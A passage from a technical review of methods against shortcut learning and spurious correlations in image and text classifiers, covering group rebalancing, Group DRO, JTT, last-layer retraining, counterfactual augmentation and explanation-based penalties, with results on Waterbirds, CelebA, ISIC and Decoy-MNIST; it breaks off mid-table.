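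Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the small groups only when the large groups were big enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better. On the real datasets, a large model trained on a balanced subset of less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all the data.

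Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, explain why deleting examples can change a linear classifier when reweighting them doesn't. If the classifier can separate the classes perfectly, enough training brings it to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Only those examples determine the boundary, so weights don't affect it, but deleting some of them can move it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for data with many extreme values, discarding examples to make the groups equal in size lowers this kind of classifier's worst-group error.

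### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses weights that change during training. It aims to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over groups g of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa and colleagues developed a stable way to train for this goal in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the computer updates the weights,

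q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g) / Σ_h ( q_h × exp(η L_h) ),

and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, and the loss is 2.0 in each small group and 0.1 in each large one. With a step size η of 0.01, one update raises the weight of each small group only to 0.252. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, it would reach 0.435, and the weight of each large group would fall to 0.065.

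This method also fails when the network memorises the training data. Once a network fits every training image, no group has a high loss and the group weights stop mattering. With ordinary settings on CelebA, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as standard training. The researchers then increased the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1, so that the network could no longer fit every image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training. Stopping the training early had a similar effect on Waterbirds, where Group DRO reached 86.0% and standard training 6.7%. When a network can't fit every image, standard training concentrates the errors in the small groups.

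Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.32 to the loss of a group of 10 images and 0.05 to that of a group of 490. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

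The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classifies reweighting and Group DRO as changes to the model because they leave the dataset unchanged. They count as data-centric here because, like subsampling, they use group labels to control how much each example contributes.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training image can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replace those labels with the errors of a preliminary network. The method, known as JTT, works as follows:

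1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on data in which each of these images appears several times and every other image once.

With the watermarks, the preliminary network would ideally learn the shortcut and misclassify exactly the 20 exceptions. Including each of them 49 times would then make all four groups the same size. But if the preliminary training lasts too long, the network memorises the exceptions, so there are no errors to collect.

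On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of all the errors. The errors also included many waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing these from the errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each misclassified image with a random one from the same group barely changed accuracy (86.0%). JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups, and the particular images matter little.

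JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used group labels for all the training images, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. JTT needed group labels on a validation set to choose its settings. When the researchers chose them by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% and 40.6%.

### Retraining only the last layer

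Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, exploits the core-feature information that a biased network often still carries:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Take images that the network has not trained on, with known groups, and subsample them until the groups are equal.
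3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain that layer on the balanced images.

In the simple network that computed 3 × watermark + 0.5 × mouth, the frozen layers would supply the two features, and DFR would refit only the weights 3 and 0.5. The watermark does not help predict the label on balanced images, so its weight should shrink towards zero.

The retraining set can be small. Delzer and Bender note that in the original experiments it was a quarter of the size of the training set. They add that DFR reportedly works less well when it retrains on images from the original training data. A likely reason is that the network has already memorised the exceptions among those images, so the shortcut appears to cause no errors.

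*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.3% for DFR, 91.6% for Group DRO and 70.8% for standard training. But DFR retrains on a balanced set, and the smallest group limits the size of that set. If a developer held out 200 of the thousand watermarked photographs, DFR could retrain on only about eight of them.

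### How simple balancing became a serious baseline

By 2021, researchers were comparing increasingly elaborate methods with standard training, but often not with plain subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues tested seven methods on four datasets, with 50 random combinations of settings for each. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for standard training, 74.1% for JTT, 78.4% for group reweighting, 78.8% for group subsampling and 80.5% for Group DRO. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with Group DRO.

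Subsampling also depended least on regularisation. With weak weight decay and no early stopping, its average fell by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO. On CelebA, the best reweighted network stopped training after about three passes, when it had seen only 44% of the images in the large groups, so in practice reweighting had become a kind of subsampling.

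Group DRO's lead came mostly from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. Group DRO scored 78.0% there, compared with 68.9% for subsampling. Few of the sentences contain such words, so Idrissi and colleagues suspect that strict balancing discards too much useful data in order to correct a mild problem.

They also tried balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels. Reweighting the classes gave an average of 76.2%. This helped because class imbalance and group imbalance occur together in several of these datasets. In CelebA, for example, only 15% of the people are blond. Balancing the classes would not help with the watermarked photographs, where each class already has 500 images.

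*Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broader benchmark, gave similar results for resampling, which draws training examples equally from each group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reprints some of its scores. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 62.6% with standard training, 87.4% with resampling and 89.0% with Group DRO.

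The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from five papers, in per cent.

| Paper | Standard training | Simple group balancing | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 63.7 | 88.0 | – | 91.4 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | – | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 89.1 (subsampling), 87.6 (reweighting) | 85.6 | 87.1 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, from Park and colleagues | 69.1 | 77.7 | – | 78.6 | – |
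| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8 | – | – | 91.6 | 92.3 |

The score for standard training varies by more than 20 points between papers, which use different training and tuning procedures. A new method's score therefore means little unless the same researchers also ran the simple baselines. When the same researchers ran both Group DRO and simple balancing, the two scored within 3.4 points of each other on this dataset.

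### Recent additions

Some newer methods combine balancing with a constraint on the network's internal features. Park and colleagues add a penalty to Group DRO that turns the last layer's weights away from a spurious direction and towards a core one, much as RR-ClArC uses a concept vector. They compute both directions from the network's average activations in each group. The spurious direction separates groups that share a label but differ in the spurious feature, and the core direction separates groups that share the spurious feature but differ in label. Worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 86.7% on MetaShift, another image dataset with misleading contexts. The MetaShift result was only about one point above the benchmark's scores for resampling and Group DRO.

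Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rescale the features that reach the last layer instead of changing the examples. Training is biased toward small weights, which gives an advantage to features that vary widely. If the watermark feature varies five times as widely as the mouth feature, it can have the same influence on the answer with a weight one-fifth as large. Whitening removes this advantage by making the features uncorrelated and giving them all the same variance. It requires no group labels.

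In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, about a tenth of which broke the correlation, ordinary training used the spurious feature and fitted the exceptions through random noise features. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Adding whitening to DFR also improved DFR's results.

Researchers can use image generators to enlarge the small groups instead of shrinking the large ones. Yadav and colleagues use one program to find the bird in each training photograph and another to trace its outline. An image generator then repaints everything outside the outline to match a prompt such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest". Each photograph yields four versions, with the same bird and label but different backgrounds.

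The researchers first train the network to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same bird, and then train it to classify with Group DRO. The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. When they skipped the first stage and only added the generated images to the training data, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, below the scores they list for DFR and for Group DRO without generated images. So on Waterbirds, the new images alone gave no advantage over balancing the existing ones. On MetaShift, the full method reached 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for DFR.

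### Counterfactual examples written by people

Repainting a background changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. An editor can instead change the core feature and the label, and leave everything else alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For example, "a gripping horror film" might become "a tedious horror film". The word "horror" then appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label.

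The same operation would balance the photographs. If someone edited a copy of each one to add or remove a smile, and kept the originals, the dataset would grow to 2,000 images, with 500 in each group. The editors wouldn't need to know about the watermark, because any feature they leave unchanged ends up equally common in both classes.

Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both. But this method requires a person to rewrite every example, and editors can introduce new regularities. The survey also describes an automatic version by Wang and Culotta, which replaces relevant words with their antonyms.

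### Using explanations to choose new examples

Two other methods use explanations to find out what the model relies on, but correct the model by adding training examples rather than changing the loss function. If one of them outperforms Group DRO, that is evidence that explanations are useful, but not that adding a penalty on explanations to the loss works.

Teso and Kersting (2019) introduced CAIPI in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. It runs as a conversation between a model and a person:

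1. The program picks an unlabelled photograph and shows the person the model's answer, along with an explanation of it.
2. The person corrects the answer if it is wrong. If the answer is right but the explanation points at something irrelevant, such as the watermark, the person marks that part.
3. The program makes several copies of the photograph, replaces the marked part in each with random values or with material from other images, and gives every copy the correct label.
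4. It adds the copies to the training set, retrains the model and starts again.

The person's marking is the same kind of mask that RRR uses, but CAIPI uses it to make copies of smiling faces with different content in the corners. CAIPI doesn't need gradients, so it works with any classifier. However, if the mask accidentally covers part of the mouth, the copies will have damaged evidence of the smile.

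Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks for a simpler judgement. Instead of marking a region, the person looks at an edited image and says which class it belongs to. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure:

1. Train a network, called the student, on the biased data.
2. For each image, generate a counterfactual explanation, a small but realistic edit that changes the student's answer.
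3. Show the edited image to a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, who decides whether the class has really changed.
4. If it has, discard the edited image. If it hasn't, the student has responded to something irrelevant, so add the image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the student, and repeat if necessary.

For example, the generator might fade the bold watermark on a photograph of a smiling face, and the student would then classify the image as "not smiling". The teacher still labels it as smiling, so the image joins the training set as a smiling face with a faint watermark, one of the groups that had only 10 images. If the generator produced such an image from each of the 980 ordinary photographs, each small group would grow to 500.

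These edits are hard to produce because a tiny, invisible change to the pixels can flip a network's answer without revealing what the network relies on. Delzer and Bender therefore use a generator that makes its edits through an image-generation model, which keeps them realistic. The generator computes the edits with a smoothed copy of the student, limits each edit to one feature, and prevents later edits of the same photograph from changing that feature again.

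CFKD needs no group labels and, unlike Group DRO and DFR, can work even when the small groups are empty. It is harder to use with many classes because each edit covers only one change of class, so more classes require many more edits. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, it improved accuracy on new data more consistently than the other methods.

Without group labels, developers also need another way to tell whether the correction has worked. CFKD uses feedback accuracy, the share of edited images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. It should approach 100% as the student stops using the watermark. But a shortcut that the generator never edits would not lower the score.

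## Can a model satisfy the explanation penalty and still use the shortcut?

Suppose that the strength s of the watermark is either 0 (faint) or 1 (bold) in every training photograph, and that a network adds

g(s) = 4(3s² − 2s³)

to its logit for "smiling", the internal score that it converts into a probability. The slope of g is 24s(1 − s), which is zero at s = 0 and at s = 1, so a gradient penalty on the watermark is exactly zero for every training photograph. But g(0) is 0 and g(1) is 4, so exchanging a faint watermark for a bold one raises the logit by 4. If the rest of the photograph contributes −2, the probability of "smiling" rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

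Ross and colleagues' logarithmic penalty still works when a network is very confident, but it also fails to penalize the cubic, because the logit itself is flat at both training values.

Ordinary networks can build such a curve with two ReLU units, their most common building block. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function 8 × ReLU(s − 0.25) − 8 × ReLU(s − 0.75) is flat around both training values and rises by 4 in between. A linear score can't do this because it has the same slope everywhere. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prove that for linear scores a range of explanation penalties reach zero only when the score does not depend on the feature.

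The size of the loophole depends on how sharply the curve can bend. Suppose the slope is zero at both ends and can change by at most M per unit of s. Then the slope can reach at most M/2 halfway, and the total rise is at most M/4. A rise of 4 therefore requires M to be at least 16. Forcing the network to keep M below 16 would close the loophole, but it would also limit how sharply the network can respond to the mouth.

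### Why gradient penalties need a smooth model

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a result of this kind for Gaussian processes, models that start from a probability distribution over smooth functions and narrow it down to those that fit the data. Their inputs have a core feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂. They require the slope along x₂ to be zero at every training example, as if a gradient penalty had worked perfectly. Their Theorem 1 says that moving x₂ by δ still changes the prediction by at least

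(2δα/β) × Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ means "in proportion to". The ratio α/β is the expected value of 1/θ², and θ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. To make this bound small, one has to make α/β small, which leaves only functions that vary slowly.

In principle, a developer could impose smoothness along x₂ alone, but in a neural network the usual tools, such as weight decay, smooth the response to every feature. The weight-decay term in the RRR loss therefore matters more than it seems to, but it also smooths the response to features the model should use.

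The proof covers one family of models and assumes that δ is small compared with the distance to the training examples. Heo and colleagues derive a related result for two-layer ReLU networks, where the possible change grows with the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay reduces this sum.

They also trained a small network on points in a plane, where only horizontal position should matter, so the ideal decision boundaries are vertical lines. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical beside each training point but curved in between, so the network's predictions still depended on vertical position. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

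### Changing the shortcut instead of measuring its gradient

The alternative that Heo and colleagues propose uses the same masks but computes no explanation. It alters the marked pixels and requires the network to keep giving the right answer:

loss = label loss + λ × max over ε of label loss( x + m × ε ), with every |ε_d| ≤ κ

m is the same kind of mask as in RRR, and κ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. With κ = 1, the search could turn a bold watermark into a faint one and reveal that the model relies on the cubic. With κ = 0.1, it could change the logit by only 0.11, and the model would keep using the shortcut. So κ must be large enough to change the shortcut from one value to the other.

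Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so the researchers tested three approximations:

- Avg-Ex averages the loss over random changes.
- PGD-Ex searches for a harmful change in several small steps, each of which follows the gradient of the loss.
- IBP-Ex replaces each marked pixel with a range of values, calculates a range that is certain to contain the output, and penalises the worst case within it. It scales poorly, so they recommend it only for small networks.

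Their Theorem 2 bounds the effect of the shortcut after such training:

| f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) | ≤ 2C × (α/β) × δ_max × f_max

Here δ_max is the largest distance in x₂ from any input to a training example, f_max is the largest output, and C is the largest distance in x₂ from any input to the nearest input on which training achieved a low loss. If training succeeds for every value of the shortcut, C and the bound are both zero, even if α/β is not small. In the experiment with points in a plane, IBP-Ex produced nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay. But the theorem takes C as given, so it does not guarantee that an approximate search will make C small.

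Proposition 1 describes a case in which a model trained with Avg-Ex still relies on irrelevant features. Suppose that D irrelevant features each equal the label y, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. A linear model trained with Avg-Ex, using random changes of variance 1, gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant one K/(D + K). With K = 10, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.91 with one irrelevant feature, 0.5 with ten, and 0.01 with a thousand, which is about the number of pixels in a 32-by-32 watermark. The weight falls because the model can average the irrelevant features, and the random changes to them cancel out when there are many.

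Changes that all push in the same direction would not cancel, so searching for the worst case should work better than random sampling. But the search becomes harder as the number of marked pixels grows.

### What happened in the experiments

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. In their version of Decoy-MNIST, which is harder than the original, half of each image shows the digit and the other half shows a colour that reveals the label. The halves swap places at random. In Plant, the task is to tell healthy leaves from infected ones. Standard networks use the background, so the test images have a uniform background. ISIC contains the skin lesions with coloured patches.

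The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for these three datasets. In Decoy-MNIST and Plant, each class counts as one group. The last column gives relative core sensitivity for six classes of Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with human-approved masks. This measure compares the damage from noise in relevant regions with the damage from noise in irrelevant ones, and its best possible value is 100.

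| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 | – |
| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | – |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| PGD-Ex + RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| IBP-Ex + RRR | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

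PGD-Ex beat RRR on every dataset, but its 4-point lead on ISIC is smaller than the standard deviation of RRR's score over three runs (7.4 points). Avg-Ex did much worse on Decoy-MNIST, where half of the image is irrelevant, which is consistent with Proposition 1. CDEP may have scored low because the researchers trained it without the pre-trained network that Rieger and colleagues used.

The comparison with Group DRO is weak evidence about rebalancing. Heo and colleagues call it unfair to Group DRO, because the other methods had a mask for each example. In ISIC, no malignant lesion has a patch, so reweighting the groups cannot break the link between patches and benign lesions. The Decoy-MNIST score may be a copying error, because the appendix lists the same average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and standard deviations for RRR at one setting of its penalty strength.

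A further test on Plant fits the theory closely. With weak noise added to the backgrounds of the test images, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for RRR and 67.2% for PGD-Ex combined with RRR. With the strongest noise, RRR fell to 34.8% and the combination to 50.8%, compared with 22.0% for standard training. The gradient penalty protected the network much less against large changes to the background than against small ones.

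### Why combining the two methods helped so much

On Decoy-MNIST, RRR and PGD-Ex each reached about 50%, but together they reached 95.8%. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the gradients on the training images for RRR and IBP-Ex. With RRR, the typical gradient on the coloured half was only 0.0023, which almost satisfied the penalty but was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. RRR had reduced the network's sensitivity to everything, including the digit. With IBP-Ex, the gradient on the coloured half was 6.7, but this was only 5% of the gradient on the digit. When IBP-Ex and RRR were combined, the gradient on the coloured half was low both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

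RRR's penalty was almost 3,000 times smaller than the other method's, so a developer who checked only the penalty would have preferred RRR, although the two methods had similar accuracy. Some of RRR's errors probably came from its weak response to the digit rather than from reliance on the colour, and the gradients can't separate the two causes.

Combining RRR with PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex takes more computing time than using RRR alone. On ISIC, RRR took 2.3 times as long as standard training, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long, RRR with PGD-Ex took 7 times as long, and RRR with IBP-Ex took 3.5 times as long.

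### Gains for one group, losses on cancer

On ISIC, the overall scores conceal an exchange between groups. This table gives the accuracy for each group in per cent.

| Method | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.5 | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| RRR | 99.0 | 67.1 | 63.2 |
| CDEP | 98.9 | 72.1 | 62.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 | 65.4 | 71.7 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
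| PGD-Ex + RRR | 98.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches by 11 points and lowered accuracy on malignant ones by 16. Part of that loss was probably unavoidable. If only benign lesions have patches, a lesion without one is more likely to be malignant. A network that uses this clue will correctly identify more malignant lesions but also misclassify more benign lesions without patches. Both effects should shrink once the network stops using the clue.

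But the penalty should also have made the network better at telling the lesions themselves apart, and there is no sign that it did. None of the malignant images has a patch, so the mean of the last two columns is the balanced accuracy on images without patches. This accuracy was 67.8% with standard training, 65.2% with RRR, and 70.0% with PGD-Ex and RRR together. RRR therefore raised worst-group accuracy while lowering balanced accuracy on images without patches. Each number comes from only three runs, and accuracy on malignant lesions varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 11 points for RRR.

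Heo and colleagues also tested reliance directly for three of the methods, by covering the patches on benign lesions with the average colour of the image. PGD-Ex's accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, and IBP-Ex's from 98.5% to 81.6%. Adding RRR to IBP-Ex made little difference (99.6% to 82.5%). The results varied widely between runs, but the average drops are large for networks trained specifically to ignore changes to the patch. Heo and colleagues suggest that the PGD search had not found the worst possible changes.

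### Explanations that move while the rest stays put

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), Ferreira, Titov and Aziz looked for the same failure in text. They trained a language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, to tell positive from negative film reviews, with a penalty for explanations that disagreed with the words people had marked as relevant. They trained each version 15 times from different random starting points.

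Other studies had mostly checked the result with the guided explanation method, whose output the penalty acts on. Ferreira and colleagues also used explanation methods that played no part in training. If the model really relied more on the marked words, the explanations from these methods should change too.

The researchers used three explanation methods for guidance. Last-layer attention is local because it covers only one step of the computation, while attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers and input times gradient also depends on the whole network. For checking, they added ALTI and DecompX, which trace how information from each word spreads through the layers. When they deleted the highest-scoring words or kept only those, the effect on the predictions matched the ALTI and DecompX scores best.

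The next table shows how well each explanation agreed with the human marks, measured by AUC. This is the percentage chance that the explanation ranks a random marked word above a random unmarked one, so guessing gives 50.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Attention penalty | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
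| Rollout penalty | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |

With the attention penalty, the attention score rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while ALTI rose by 5.5 points and the other scores hardly moved. In a comparison of the layers, only the last one had changed.

A model can satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut because every layer mixes information between words. By the last layer, the internal representation of "gripping" may also carry information from "horror". The model can then put all its final attention on "gripping", the marked word, and still use "horror". The loss doesn't discourage this because the penalty applies only to the final attention. Heo and colleagues saw a similar weakness in an image network. With an attention penalty, worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST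 stayed at 8.1%, while PGD-Ex raised it to 37.4%.

The ordinary rollout penalty had almost no effect, even on rollout itself. The researchers had chosen the penalty strength by the label loss, and that favoured settings at which the model barely reduced the penalty. They therefore tried a constrained version:

minimise the label loss, subject to explanation penalty ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest penalty the model could reach when trained on the explanations alone. Under this constraint, guidance by rollout changed every explanation, and DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3, but guidance by attention still changed little besides attention. A penalty that covers all the layers is much harder to satisfy without changing what the model uses.

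### More plausible explanations did not mean better predictions

Ferreira and colleagues then tested the models on reviews from other sources, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The constrained rollout model, which did rely more on the marked words, scored lower on every source.

| Test data | Standard | Attention penalty | Rollout, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
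| Same source | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| IMDB | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Constrained guidance by input-times-gradient did even worse, scoring 75.8 on Movies. The attention penalty gave small gains on new sources, mainly because fewer of the 15 runs performed badly.

Agreement between explanations and human marks did not predict which individual models would do well on new data, whether the researchers measured it on the original source or on the new reviews. The F1 score on the original source did not predict this either. The researchers conclude that greater reliance on the marked words does not seem to be the cause of the gains.

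*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) also related attention penalties to the quality of human rationales. It found that highly informative rationales were not likely to help a model classify the text correctly.

The constrained models are extreme cases because b was close to the minimum, so milder pressure might have done less harm. But when Ferreira and colleagues increased the ordinary penalty step by step, the label loss rose as the explanation penalty fell, and it rose more steeply for rollout than for attention. The words people mark may be enough to justify a label without being all the useful evidence. The study shows that an explanation can improve without a matching change in what the model uses. But it covers one task and one model, with no planted shortcut in the data, so it doesn't show how often a known shortcut survives when the explanation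 improves.

### When explanations disagree

More generally, people can change an explanation drastically without changing the prediction. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) attributes this largely to the curvature of the network's decision function. The cubic example also depends on curvature.

Checking with several explanation methods makes such failures easier to notice, but a second method can be wrong too. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, trained networks on the original Decoy-MNIST and measured how much of the grey square each explanation highlighted. With RRR, this share fell from 23.1% to 0.0% for input gradients, the method that the training guided. It fell only from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM, and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of an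 image. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) also reports contradictory maps from explanation methods that the training had not guided.

Test accuracy, measured with random shades in the squares, rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without the squares. A network that still depended heavily on the shade could hardly have scored that high. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the remaining LIME highlights as continued reliance on wrong reasons, but LIME may be highlighting features the network does not use. Adebayo and colleagues had already found that explanations can do this.

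Penalising several explanations at once improved most of the scores. With input gradients and Grad-CAM both in the loss, the Grad-CAM share was 3.1%, but the LIME share was still 29.6%. Test accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.1%. In this experiment, the cleaner maps did not measurably reduce the network's use of the square any further.

In the text experiments, the attention penalty left the DecompX score almost unchanged and raised the ALTI score by only 5.5 points. This is good evidence against a large shift towards the marked words, because the deletion tests supported both methods and only the last layer had changed. Replacing the unmarked words and recording the predictions would have measured reliance more directly.

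### Penalties that are harder to satisfy

Defenders of explanation penalties can reply that these failures come from weak explanations, and that a better one would leave fewer ways around the penalty. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient but penalise its largest value in a region around each example:

loss = label loss + λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < r of ‖ m × ∇f( x + m × ξ ) ‖

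With a radius r of 0.6, the search on the cubic would reach s = 0.5, where the slope is 6. If the slope stays below d everywhere between two watermarks, exchanging them can change the output by at most d times the distance between them. So a small penalty now implies a small effect, provided that the search finds the largest slope and its region covers everything between the two watermarks.

The method, called R4, comes in versions that sample random points, search step by step, or calculate a guaranteed upper limit. The version with the guaranteed limit reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% on the original Decoy-MNIST, 82.3% on Plant and 71.5% on ISIC, compared with 85.4%, 64.8% and 63.0% for RRR. Random sampling did best on ISIC, with 78.2%, but this was 9 points below its average group accuracy. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image barely improved on RRR for these three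 datasets.

An explanation that would detect the cubic can still make a poor penalty. Integrated gradients add up the slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For the cubic, starting from s = 0, they attribute to a bold watermark its full effect of 4. But when Heo and colleagues used them as a penalty on their Decoy-MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for plain gradients.

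*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbations to produce the explanation itself. The method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction when everything else is blank and lowers it when removed. The penalty applies when the selected regions lie outside the object's mask. A flat gradient doesn't let the model avoid this penalty, because the search removes whole regions.

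They then checked the networks with two other kinds of explanation, and agreement with the masks improved in five of six cases. For ResNet-101, the share of images where Grad-CAM pointed at the object rose from 37.9% to 48.9%. They caution that this agreement does not prove what the network relies on.

Chen and colleagues also trained other networks using the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds in the training images. Across six combinations of network and dataset, average accuracy was 68.6% with their penalty, 67.6% with removed backgrounds and 67.4% with replaced ones. The penalty gave the highest accuracy in three of the six. The test images were ordinary ones, so these figures do not show which networks would be most accurate when the background is misleading.

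Penalties on concept vectors can fail in a different way. When Fel and colleagues penalised reliance on a fixed "background" direction while the whole network continued to train, the network began to represent the background along another direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing the direction often enough during training largely solved this problem on their version of Waterbirds. Dreyer and colleagues avoid it by freezing the lower layers.

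The reply works against the cubic, and almost completely against planted shortcuts in small images. It is less convincing for the skin lesions, where covering a patch still changed many answers after training on perturbations, and for the text experiments, where the harder penalty changed what the model used but made its predictions worse. The methods with the strongest guarantees also depend least on explanations. R4 limits how far the output can move, and the perturbation methods compute no explanations, so they keep only the human mask from the original idea.

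## When robustness improves, is it because the explanations were corrected?

Several of the methods described so far raised accuracy on data where the shortcut misleads, but the human masks may not be the reason. Any extra term in the loss changes how a network trains, and this one might keep the network from fitting the training data so closely, regardless of what the masks mark.

The way to find out is to keep the method and change the masks. With the thousand photographs, a researcher would train four networks:

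- one without a penalty
- one with correct masks, over the watermark
- one with inverted masks, over everything except the watermark
- one with random masks, each over a patch of the same size in a random place

If the content of the masks matters, the network trained with correct masks should do best and the one trained with inverted masks should do badly. If all three penalised networks improve equally, something other than the content of the masks caused the gain.

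Random masks are easy to get wrong. Shuffling the correct masks among the photographs would change nothing here, because the watermark is always in the same corner. Drawing new masks at every training step gives an expected penalty of q × Σ_d g_d², where q is each pixel's probability of falling under the mask and g_d is the gradient that RRR penalises at pixel d. Correct masks should still beat this penalty, but it smooths the model's response to the whole image and so also discourages reliance on the watermark.

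### Random cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on HINT and SCR, which train a network to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant to a question. They used VQA-CPv2, where the common answers differ between training and test. All versions started from the same trained network, UpDn, and differed only in their cues, the importance scores for the image regions. Irrelevant cues were 1 minus the human scores. Random cues were random numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed at the start or redrawn on every pass through the data.

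The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
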